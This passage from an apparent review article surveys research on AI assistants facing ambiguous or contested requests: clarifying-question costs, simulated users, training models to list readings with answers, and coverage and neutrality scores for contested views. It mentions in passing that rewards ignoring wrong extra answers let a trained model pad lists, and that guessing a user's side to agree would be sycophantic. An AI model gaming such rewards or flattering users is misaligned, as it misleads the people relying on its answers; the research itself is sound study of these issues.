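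They tested it on several tasks, including two guessing games with different stakes. Identifying an animal from a list of 100 earns the assistant 1 point, while identifying a patient's illness from a list of 15 earns 10. When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini 2.5 Flash halved its questions about animals, from 8.5 to 4.2 per game, but only reduced its medical questions from 7.6 to 7.0, as an assistant that takes stakes into account should. The OpenAI model in the same test only went from 11.8 to 11.5 questions about animals.

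The paper describes one pair of games in detail, comparing the value-of-information method with a rival that stopped asking questions once the model reported 90 per cent confidence. The rival took 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while the value-of-information method took 8. In the medical game, the rival stopped after 9 questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method asked 13 and got it right.

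Across a range of question costs, Dong and colleagues compared the method with the best of several rivals, including asking a fixed number of questions and stopping at a set confidence. They had tuned each rival separately for every cost. These are the combined scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two games:

| Cost of a question | Best rival | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | **8.64** |
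| 0.02 | 6.88 | **7.72** |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | **5.01** |
| 0.10 | **2.28** | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | **0** | −0.96 |

When questions carried the highest penalty, the best policy was to ask none. A method that correctly estimated the value of its questions would do at least as well on average, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. A score of −0.96 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how useful its questions would be. The team did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

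Both rules give every question the same penalty, a simplification that Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Most people would mind a tenth question more than a first. The games are also much simpler than ordinary requests, because the assistant starts with a complete list of possible answers.

### Asking badly

Setting a penalty for each question also assumes that the questions are good. Dutta and colleagues measured how often they aren't. They built a simulated user with a short list of preferences, just enough to settle what an ambiguous request means. For a request about a company's senior employees, one preference might be that "senior" refers to age, not job title. The simulated user reveals a preference when the assistant asks about it or gives an answer that breaks it. If the assistant asks about anything else, the simulated user tells it to use its best judgement. The conversation ends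 when the answer fits all the preferences, or after ten turns.

The team then counts three signs of dissatisfaction, none of which appears in a clean interaction. The first is a wrong assumption that the user has to correct. The second is a question that the assistant has already asked or the user has already settled. The third is an irrelevant question, which counts for less early in a conversation, when the assistant has had little chance to learn what matters.

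They gave GPT-5.4 the ambiguous AmbigQA questions with different instructions:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Always ask | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Optimised prompt | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

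Always asking cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it more than doubled the length of conversations, made fewer of them clean and slightly lowered accuracy. It added more than four turns for each wrong assumption it prevented. Users had already answered many of the extra questions. In one pattern, the user explains what "why" means in a question, and the model responds by splitting that explanation into finer and finer distinctions. In another, the model works out the right reading and still asks the user to confirm it.

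To produce the optimised prompt, a coding assistant reviewed 600 conversations for recurring mistakes and revised the prompt to prevent them. Half of the conversations had no instruction, and half had the instruction to always ask. The resulting rules for the model are to ask about all the ambiguities in one turn, treat each reply as final, and follow ordinary conventions without asking. Another rule is not to assume the most famous reading, because the model had tended to choose the US over the UK and films over radio programmes. With this prompt, conversations took about one and a half extra turns for each wrong assumption prevented. The share of clean interactions rose by nearly eight points, well beyond the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about three points.

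Even so, six in ten conversations with the best prompt contained at least one of the three faults. Every question in the test was ambiguous, and both the always-ask instruction and the optimised prompt stated this. The results therefore can't show how often the prompt would make a model ask for clarification when the user had already been clear.

Whether always asking helps also depends on the task. When GPT-5.4 had to draw charts from a table of data, always asking raised the share of clean interactions from 19.9 to 29.6 per cent, close to the optimised prompt's 32.0. A table limits the possible readings, so the model asked few pointless questions. But for database queries, always asking lowered the share from 36.0 to 17.4 per cent.

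### How people respond to questions

Real users seem to mind good questions less than these penalties imply. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with 163 people who brought their own health questions. In the first, participants compared an assistant that answered immediately with one that asked questions for four turns before answering, and eight of ten preferred the one that asked questions first. One said it was more like talking to a doctor.

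The questions had to be easy to notice, though. In the second study, the assistant put its questions in the middle or at the end of longer answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. Another thought they were rhetorical. The team then tried putting the questions in the main conversation and the assistant's best answer so far in a separate column. This layout makes a question less of a burden because the user doesn't have to wait for an answer while replying.

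In the largest study, 130 people used both this assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found the one that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which they would use next time. The assistants also differed in layout, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the columns. It measured people's opinions of the conversations and did not check whether the health information was right.

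In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with an assistant's answer. They gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The team had written the assistant's answers in advance, and two of every three broke a requirement stated in the task. In one, the user needed a lock installed within a week, but the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive.

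People who answered the assistant's questions first felt better understood and were more satisfied than people who weren't asked anything, and they rated the effort of answering at only 2.8 out of 7. They spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. They accepted 76 per cent of the correct answers unchanged, compared with 61 per cent in the other group, but they also accepted more of the flawed ones, 52 per cent compared with 39.

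They were least careful about the topics the assistant had raised. When the flaw was in a part of the answer that a question had covered, they accepted the answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when the flaw was elsewhere. For example, a user who has told the assistant that she wants to install the lock herself may see that the recommended lock allows this and not notice that it will arrive too late. The study doesn't show whether the exchange itself or the more personal answer made people less careful, because the two came together, as they normally would in real use.

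The reward formula leaves out this drawback. If one answer in ten has a flaw, then at the study's acceptance rates users would act on a flawed answer 3.9 per cent of the time without questions and 5.2 per cent of the time with them. Asking would have to reduce the share of flawed answers from 10 to 7.5 per cent to offset this increase. A question that settles the user's meaning may well do that, but the two questions in this study concerned preferences and did nothing to prevent the flaws. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants apply extra checks to the parts of an answer that follow from the user's replies.

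### What simulated users cannot show

The simulated users in these experiments could not have revealed any of this. They read every word of an answer, so they never overlook a question in the middle of it. Dutta and colleagues' simulated user never accepts an answer that breaks its preferences, whereas the people in the smart-lock study often did. It also always has a reply to a relevant question, while a real user may not have thought about the matter or may give up. Dutta and colleagues say they designed it for controlled experiments and did not mean it to copy real people.

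Simulators that do try to act like people have other faults. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The people often left details out, and 29 per cent of their messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. The models tended to be polite and to give all the relevant information at the start. The assistant completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it gave the assistant higher scores than the people did for naturalness and for willingness to use it again.

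Such simulators volunteer information, which makes questions look less necessary than they are with people, and rarely lose patience, which makes questions look less burdensome. These errors mislead designers in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel out. More capable models aren't reliably more realistic, and when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people behave, it resembled them less overall.

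The errors are also larger for some users than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) worked with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that simulated the user could shift an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points, more than the improvement from the optimised prompt in the previous experiment. Simulation is still a quick way to compare many policies, but a designer should test the best few with people before choosing one.

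### Setting the prices

Berant and colleagues take the penalties as given and leave inferring them from users' behaviour to later work. For now, designers have to estimate them from the user's task and device.

Stakes are the easiest to include. If accuracy matters ten times as much as usual, the designer can multiply it by ten, which leads to the same choice as dividing both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by ten. In the third row of the Louisville table, where $\alpha = 35$ and $\beta = 5$, guessing scored highest. Dividing both by ten gives 70 for guessing, 96.5 for asking and 85 for listing, so the assistant should ask. The driver who wants a quick guess about basketball would want the assistant to ask if the request were about a medicine dose. When one mistake is much worse than another, as with deleting files, a single multiplier isn't enough and the designer has to value each outcome separately.

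Screen size mainly affects $\beta$, the burden each word places on the reader. On a desktop monitor, people can skim a list and ignore what doesn't apply to them, so $\beta$ can be low and listing will often be the best choice. On a phone, the same list may push the answer off the screen. A phone can make questions easier to answer, though, if the user can tap one of two buttons instead of typing, which should take more effort.

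Extra words are even more of a burden in speech, where 30 of them take 12 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute. A voice assistant must therefore usually choose between guessing and asking a short question. Berant and colleagues point out that people who normally dislike back-and-forth may accept it when they can't take in a long answer, for example while driving. A voice assistant might therefore combine a high $\beta$ with a moderate $\alpha$, and ask "Men's or women's?"

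Clarifying questions can intrude on users' privacy, and they can delay the work when no one is there to answer. Dong and colleagues note that resolving an ambiguity can mean asking for sensitive details such as medical symptoms, and that users should always be able to decline and carry on without answering. An assistant tidying a desktop overnight may have to wait until morning for a reply, so it should sort the files and leave the deletions for the user to approve.

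## Pairing each reading with its own answer

An assistant that lists several readings has to write the list so that users can find the answer they wanted. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of asking a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The user may want only films that cost 20 million, or every horror film plus the thrillers that cost 20 million.

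The assistant answers by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and each reading needs a different one:

| Reading | Condition in the query |
|---|---|
| The budget applies to both genres | `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20` |
| The budget applies only to thrillers | `genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20` |

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the brackets change which films the budget applies to, and no single query fits both readings. Merging the two results doesn't help, because every film in the first is also in the second. The merged table is the same as the second result, so a user who wanted only films with a 20-million budget also gets horror films that cost far more.

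A paragraph can hold several answers, but it often doesn't show which reading of the question each one answers. In another of their examples, a user reading about the history of Silesia asks when Bohemia ruled there, and then "What other state ruled it?" A long answer names Greater Moravia, the Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire in one sentence. A multi-answer that pairs each reading with its answer specifies that Greater Moravia ruled before Bohemia, the early Polish state after Bohemia, and the Holy Roman Empire in the 14th century.

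### Training a model to write the pairs

Saparina and Lapata train a model to produce these pairs by reinforcement learning:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason about what the user might mean, then write up to five readings, each followed by its answer. A clear request should get one pair.
2. The model writes the pairs in sequence. Each new pair depends on the text so far, which encourages the model to move on to a different reading.
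3. A program compares the model's answers with the known valid ones. For SQL, it runs the queries and gives a similarity of 1 if the results are the same and 0 if they aren't. For answers in prose, it measures how many words overlap.
4. The program matches the model's answers to the known ones, one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total similarity. Repeating a correct answer therefore earns nothing extra.
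5. The program computes a reward from the matches, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The training data needs only a list of valid answers for each request. Nobody has to write out the readings or any clarifying questions, which would take much more work.

The reward is recall for ambiguous requests and precision for clear ones:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(p,a)\in M^*} \text{sim}(p,a) \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,a)\in M^*} \text{sim}(p,a)$$

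Here $A$ is the set of valid answers, $P$ is the set of answers the model gave, and $M^*$ is the best matching between them. Suppose the model writes three queries for the film request, and two of them match the two valid answers. Recall is $(1+1)/2 = 1$, the maximum. If the request is "Show horror films" and one of three queries is correct, precision is $1/3$. It would have been 1 if the model had given only the correct query.

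### Extra answers that cost nothing

The third query in the film example was wrong, but it did not lower the reward, and a fourth and fifth wrong query wouldn't have either. The model can learn to keep its lists short only from the clear requests, so the number of clear requests in training matters.

A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose the model can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, every ambiguous request has two valid answers, and the model always writes the valid answers first. Its average reward then depends on the mix of training requests:

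| Answers per request | 75% of requests ambiguous | 30% of requests ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | **0.85** |
| 2 | **0.88** | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

About 30 per cent of the requests in Saparina and Lapata's SQL training data are ambiguous, which favours single answers. They repeated the ambiguous requests until these made up 75 per cent of the data, which favours lists of answers and penalises overlong lists only lightly. When they trained on the original mix instead, the model found every valid answer for 9.2 per cent of ambiguous requests, down from 74.1 per cent, while its precision on those requests rose from 77.5 to 85.0 per cent. They attribute this to the clear requests, which are easier and dominated the training.

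The paper's appendices contain no direct remedy for wrong extra answers. The training algorithm has a length penalty, but it applies only to responses that exceed a set maximum. The limit of five keeps the lists from growing longer, and Saparina and Lapata suggest deleting any query that returns the same results as another.

A more direct remedy is to reward the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) do in *A²Search*. If a question has two valid answers, a model that finds both would score 0.80 if it gave three answers in total and 0.57 if it gave five. Their 7-billion-parameter model answers factual questions with a search tool and gives 1.51 answers per question on average. They didn't try the reward on database requests.

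### Coverage and precision

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. For SQL they used Ambrosia, a dataset of their own whose test set has 131 ambiguous requests and 309 clear ones. They compared the result with larger models that received the same prompt but no training, and with the same small model after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses. Full coverage in this table means that the model found every valid answer:

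| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Full coverage, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompt only | 46.2% | 48.9% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort, prompt only | 50.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 68.5% | 75.6% | 58.8% | **74.7%** |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | **82.4%** | **77.5%** | **74.1%** | **74.7%** |

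Some of the trained models' lead comes from practice on Ambrosia's style of request and database, so the researchers also tested them on AmbiQT, a benchmark with real databases in which two columns or tables may fit the same description. Full coverage there was 49.1 per cent after reinforcement learning but 9.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had mostly learned Ambrosia's patterns. The untrained 235-billion-parameter model reached 38.2 per cent, much closer to the reinforcement-learning model than on Ambrosia, and had higher precision (63.2 per cent compared with 58.2).

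Reinforcement learning worked less well in conversation. On Abg-CoQA, a dataset of follow-up questions about a passage, the model trained with reinforcement learning achieved full coverage on 61.0 per cent of ambiguous questions, but its precision on clear questions was only 40.7 per cent. More than half of its answers to the clear questions were wrong or unnecessary. The fine-tuned model had a precision of 70.6 per cent on clear questions but achieved full coverage on only 20.3 per cent of ambiguous ones.

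Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety matters, listing too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That argument is good when the assistant might delete files, but weaker for questions about a passage. In Abg-CoQA, 88 per cent of the test questions are clear, so most users would read alternatives they didn't need.

### Do the readings explain the answers?

The readings are for the user and do little for coverage. A version of the model trained to list answers without readings did about as well, with full coverage of 71.8 per cent on Ambrosia and 61.8 per cent on Abg-CoQA. But few users can tell which of two SQL queries they wanted just by looking at them, so the description beside each query has to be right.

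To check the descriptions, Saparina and Lapata took 30 ambiguous examples from each dataset and asked three people whether each reading fitted its answer. The judges accepted 90.0 per cent of the pairs from Abg-CoQA and 91.7 per cent of those from Ambrosia. They judged each pair separately and could accept a reading that explained a wrong answer, so the figures don't show whether a user could choose correctly from the whole list.

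The model's actual response to the film request shows why that matters. The model wrote five readings, each with a description and an SQL query. Two of the queries apply the budget to both genres and two apply it only to thrillers, so the response would earn full recall. The fifth looks for films in both genres at once, but it can never return anything. The model did not state in any of the five descriptions that the budget applies only to thrillers, so a user who wanted every horror film would have to notice the missing brackets in the SQL to pick the right query. Deleting duplicate results would shorten the list to three but would not fix this.

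In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) retested the trained model at the US bank Capital One. The model wrote five queries for every Ambrosia request, clear or ambiguous. These gave three distinct results on average, although the average request has only about 1.4 valid answers. On 336 of the 440 requests, the queries gave more distinct results than there were valid answers. Only 131 requests are ambiguous, so at least 205 of the 309 clear ones must have received an invalid result.

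This makes the model's precision on Ambrosia look better than it is. No request in the dataset has more than three valid answers, so a list of five could score at most 60 per cent if each valid answer counted once. Yin and colleagues measured 75.8 per cent, close to the original figures, so repeats of a correct answer seem to count as correct too.

Their own system needs no extra training. It prompts one model for the most likely reading and another for a different one, runs the query for each, and drops any reading that doesn't change the result. It returned an average of 1.76 results per request. When the prompt contained the whole database, the system found 81.8 per cent of the valid answers, compared with 85.4 per cent for the trained model. When the prompt contained only the database's structure, as a company might prefer for privacy, it found 75.7 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent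 for the trained model.

The system also writes better descriptions because it sees the results first. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", it offers two readings. One covers programmes and spas that each cost $150, and returns two results. The other covers programmes at $150 and day spas at any price, and returns six. The user can see how the readings differ without looking at any SQL.

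### Long answers that mix readings

Long prose answers suit readers who want an overview, but they can easily leave out a reading. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests this with multi-step questions. One example is which "pickup" has sold best for the maker of the "Mustang". Mustang is the name of both a Ford car and a Fender guitar, so "pickup" could mean a truck or a guitar component. A model that interprets "Mustang" only as the car misses the ambiguity in "pickup" too.

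The reference answers in MARCH each combine two answers in one sentence. The best system included 38.7 per cent of the expected answers in its responses, while people with web access included 73.0 per cent on a sample of 60 questions. That system wrote out the possible readings before searching for evidence on each, and without this step the same model included 25.1 per cent. The scores suggest that a model should separate the readings first, even if it combines the answers later. They don't show that answering in prose causes the low scores, because much of the difficulty comes from the search.

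*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises long answers as complex and redundant. It pairs each answer with a citation and the condition that makes the answer correct. For "Who was the king of England in 1688?", it gives James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. In its tests, models that identified the conditions before answering performed 20 per cent better.

Stating conditions also makes mistakes easier to spot, because a reader can check a date attached to one answer more easily than a vague sentence about both kings. For example, the paper dates William's accession to December 1688, but by the modern calendar he accepted the crown in February 1689.

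### Drawing several separate samples

A designer could also ask an ordinary model the same question several times and collect the different answers. Saparina and Lapata tried this with the untrained Qwen3 4B. Even with ten samples, it never found every valid answer to an ambiguous Ambrosia request. On Abg-CoQA, full coverage rose from 10.6 per cent with one sample to 18.7 per cent with ten, but it was 35.8 per cent when the model was asked for several answers in one response. In their test of GPT-5.5, described earlier, Tang and colleagues also found that asking directly for alternatives recovered more answers than repeated sampling.

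These tests used models that had not been trained to give several answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, made a fairer comparison by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on medical diagnosis, one to give a single diagnosis and the other to give three different ones in one response. When each produced 30 diagnoses for a patient, the single-answer model gave about four distinct ones and the multi-answer model about eight. The multi-answer model needed 56 per cent as much text, because the single-answer model repeated much of the same reasoning in each response.

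But the multi-answer model's first diagnosis was correct 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the single-answer model. A user who reads only the first diagnosis would more often have seen the right one from the single-answer model. The two models tied on trivia questions, though, and the multi-answer model's first attempt was better in programming.

### Giving each reading its own call

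Saparina and Lapata conclude that handling ambiguity well depends more on targeted training than on model size. Newer models weaken that conclusion, because they can often work out the answers they leave out. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on requests such as one for the "average rental price per day" of a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The average of the two daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average rental period is $1.50.

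The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and give queries for other readings. For some ambiguous requests, the models could compute both readings when asked for each one alone. They still returned both for only 15 to 58 per cent of these requests.

Xu and colleagues therefore have the model first decide whether a request has more than one reading, then answer each reading in a separate call. Compared with a single answer, this raised full coverage by 29 to 63 percentage points without lowering precision on clear requests. Because a single answer can't contain two readings, that gain is essentially the method's entire full-coverage rate, and many requests still received an incomplete list. In simulated conversations, the method needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. A designer with access to a strong model can try this before training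 a model, though each extra call adds to the running cost.

### When there are more than five readings

Saparina and Lapata use at most five pairs because five is enough for most ambiguous questions in existing datasets. About 7 per cent of the questions in AmbigQA have more than five readings, and one has 41. For these questions, Saparina and Lapata suggest that the assistant ask what the user means. Even a shorter list has to be useful enough to justify its length, as the pricing rule in the previous section shows.

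Readings multiply when a request is ambiguous in several independent ways. If the film request also left open which of two budget columns to use and whether to include short films, it would have eight readings. One question about the budget's scope would reduce them to four, few enough to list.

Working out the readings first also leads to better clarifying questions. Saparina and Lapata had a model write an open-ended question for each ambiguous Ambrosia request, used a larger model to simulate the possible replies, and collected the resulting answers. Full coverage was 8.4 per cent when the untrained 4-billion-parameter model wrote the question unaided, and 59.5 per cent when it was given the trained model's reading–answer pairs. Listing the pairs directly achieved 74.1 per cent, although none of the models had been trained to ask questions.

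They propose combining the two by offering the readings as multiple-choice options, with space for users to type a meaning that isn't listed. They haven't tested this with people, and they compared formats using automatic scores, so it's unclear whether users would prefer a list of pairs, a question or a single answer.

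## Covering the range of views on contested questions

A contested question, such as whether the US government should tighten gun control, has no agreed answer, whereas each of the two readings of the film request has its own correct query. An assistant can argue for one position or set out several. If it sets out several, its designer has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include and how many can fit in an answer.

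### Scoring coverage

Overton pluralism asks for the whole range of reasonable views in one response. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this aim into a score. For a question $x$ with a set of reasonable views $W(x)$, the coverage of model $M$'s response is

$$\text{Coverage}(M, x) = \frac{\text{number of views in } W(x) \text{ that the response represents}}{|W(x)|}$$

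The OvertonScore is the average coverage over $n$ questions, with a maximum of 1:

$$\text{OvertonScore}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Coverage}(M, x_i)$$

The people who hold a view decide whether a response represents it. In the experiments, they rated each response from 1 (not at all represented) to 5 (fully represented), and a view counted as covered if its holders rated the response at least 4 on average.

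On gun policy, the team found six views among its participants. Suppose a response represents only two of them. About 61 per cent of participants held the first, that stricter laws would reduce violence. About 5 per cent held the second, which accepts some regulation but affirms the right to own guns. Coverage is 2/6, or about 0.33. A weighted version of the score adds the shares of participants who hold the represented views, which gives 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66.

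The choice between unweighted and weighted coverage matters most when a response has room for only one more view. Adding a view that 5 per cent of people hold raises unweighted coverage by 0.17 and weighted coverage by 0.05. Unweighted coverage suits a designer who wants to protect minority views from omission, while weighted coverage suits one who wants most users to find their own view.

OpenAI's o4-mini received these same two scores on the gun question. The other seven models in the study covered none of the six views.

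### Finding the views by vote

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The study used 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft and whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote their own view, rated the responses of eight models, and voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

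A program then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one view, so the participants' votes, rather than a language model, determined which opinions belonged together. The groups were fairly coherent, since people approved on average of 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups.

The models scored about 0.35 to 0.41. A response that satisfied only one group on every question would score 0.169, so the models represented more than one group's view. But counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.687. Nearly a third of the views were missing from all eight responses, as judged by the people who held them.

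The models do worse on the weighted scores. A response that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models fell below that. This favours giving a single answer if the designer cares mainly about how many users find their own view in the response. But that comparison assumes one response could satisfy everyone in the largest group, and the team suspects that large groups are harder to satisfy because their members disagree about what represents them.

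Some of the "views" were also held by very few people. Each question had about 60 participants, and two of the nine views on the death penalty were held by one person each, together 3.3 per cent of participants. The unweighted score gives each of these people the same weight as the largest group. A view held by one person falls well short of the popular support that Sorensen and colleagues accept as a sign that an answer is reasonable, though evidence could still qualify it. Low scores therefore partly reflect how finely the program divided opinion, which it split into 17 views on defunding the police but only three on transgender rights.

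The eight models date from 2025 or earlier. The team later had an automated judge score three newer ones on the political questions, and none beat o4-mini's 0.362. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188. Rankings depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score of the original eight on politics and the highest on everyday values, so a designer shouldn't assume that a model will cover one kind of question well because it does so for another.

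### Why neutrality is a different aim

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a slight tendency for models that covered more views to seem more politically slanted. They compared their coverage scores with an existing dataset in which people had judged the political slant of responses to the same questions. Across the seven models in both studies, the correlation between coverage and perceived slant was −0.41.

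Seven models are too few to establish this, because a correlation at least that strong would turn up more than a third of the time even if coverage and slant were unrelated. The result does show that high coverage and strong slant can go together, and the gun question helps explain how. o4-mini represented supporters of stricter laws and people with a mixed position, but none of the other four groups. A firm supporter of gun rights could fairly call that slanted, even though no other model covered more. A bland centrist answer may also represent very few people even though nobody finds it biased.

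Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no response can be fully neutral. A moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and declining to answer tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that designers can only approximate neutrality, and that presenting all reasonable views is one of several ways to do so, along with refusing to answer and labelling biased answers.

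A more practical definition comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the average approval that a response receives from the two sides of an issue. The team first discards any response that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. From the remaining set $\mathcal{P}$, it picks the response with the most equal approval:

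$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The first step is necessary because a refusal might annoy both sides equally, and equal annoyance isn't worth aiming for.

The team tested this on 20 divisive issues with 7,434 people in the United States. The prompts came from real Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote a default response, one response for each side, and a balanced response with a short paragraph for each side. Participants rated their approval, which the team converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

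| GPT-5.4's response | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Approval of the balanced response was about 0.06 lower than approval of a response on the person's own side. By these figures, an assistant that always took a side would have to guess the user's side correctly about 78 per cent of the time to match the balanced response's approval. Trying to guess the user's side in order to agree with it would be sycophantic, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that sycophancy can collapse pluralism for the individual user.

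The balanced response did worse than average on some issues. On abortion, it lost 26 per cent among conservatives, and on defunding the police, it lost 14 per cent among liberals. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

They also criticise the OvertonScore because it always rises when a response adds another view, even if the addition puts off other readers or makes the response too long. This is true of the definition but not quite of the experiment, where a view counts as covered only if its holders give high ratings. A paragraph for gun-control supporters could therefore lower the ratings from gun owners and remove their view from the count. The criticism has more force when a program checks whether each view appears in the text, because putting off some readers then doesn't lower the score.

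### Unequal emphasis

A response can include every view and still favour one. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) gives the example of an answer by Grok 4 on abolishing capital punishment. The answer raises arguments on both sides, but brings up those for abolition only to dismiss them.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured such differences in 6,645 responses by eight models to 28 debate questions. They compared the responses with a list of 243 arguments for and against, written by a professional debater, and recorded which arguments each response asserted, how many words it gave to each, and which side it put first. All eight models gave more space to socially libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones, and more to economically left-wing arguments than to right-wing ones. On social questions, 62.5 per cent of responses opened with a libertarian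 argument. Responses that opened with an authoritarian argument dismissed it 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for libertarian openings.

The economic result is based on only nine questions. The measurements also don't show whether the favoured arguments were better, so an exactly even split isn't necessarily the right target. But a designer who checks only that both sides appear will miss this kind of lean. Balancing the space and order takes less work than finding more views, and a simple way to balance the space is to use two equal paragraphs, as in Stray and colleagues' balanced response.

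### What earlier training did to the range of views

Training an assistant to be helpful makes its answers to a question more alike, but Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that a single answer then included much of the variety previously spread across several answers. They compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 before and after this training, using 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and sampling five answers to each.

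Before training, most responses gave a plain yes or no. Afterwards, many more presented both sides. Responses also became about eleven times as long and more similar to each other, with average vocabulary overlap rising from 0.17 to 0.36. Most of the information that only the untrained model had given was unhelpful. Distributional pluralism fell, while Overton pluralism rose.

Llama 2 is now mainly of historical interest, and presenting "both sides" is a less demanding standard than presenting the six views on gun policy. More pluralism also isn't always better. One of the questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that presents both sides as equals is worse than a plain no.

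### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover more views without any instruction to do so. They started with about 31,000 situations, such as playing video games when there is no work to do, each paired with at least five perspectives. The training then went as follows:

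1. The model learns from 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose for the user.
2. It writes several responses to the same situation.
3. A small language model compares each perspective in the list with the reference perspectives. A program pairs them one to one, accepting only pairs that are similar enough, so that repeating a perspective earns no extra credit for coverage.
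4. The program gives each response a reward of up to 1.5 for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for correct formatting.
5. Training makes the responses that score above the average for their group more likely.

The coverage reward rises in steps. Suppose there are five reference perspectives, and a well-formatted response lists four different ones, three of which match. Covering 3/5 of the references earns 1.2, and the full rewards for variety and format bring the total to 1.7. A fourth match would raise the total to the maximum of 2.0, so finding the fifth would add nothing. Adding two different perspectives that match no reference would leave the total at 1.7, because this reward, like the recall reward for database queries in the previous section, does not penalize wrong additions. Adding two near-repeats instead would reduce the total to 1.3.

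The penalty for repetition kept the answers short. When the team removed it, responses kept growing after the first 20 training steps as the model added words to raise its chance of another match, but coverage stayed about the same.

Fu and colleagues tested the models in two ways. First, a separate model estimated how strongly each response implied the reference perspectives for new situations from the same dataset. They then used the 60 questions from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with an altered judge. The untrained models received a prompt that asked for several perspectives:

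| Model | Match with reference perspectives | Score on the 60 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | **47.2** | 0.428 |
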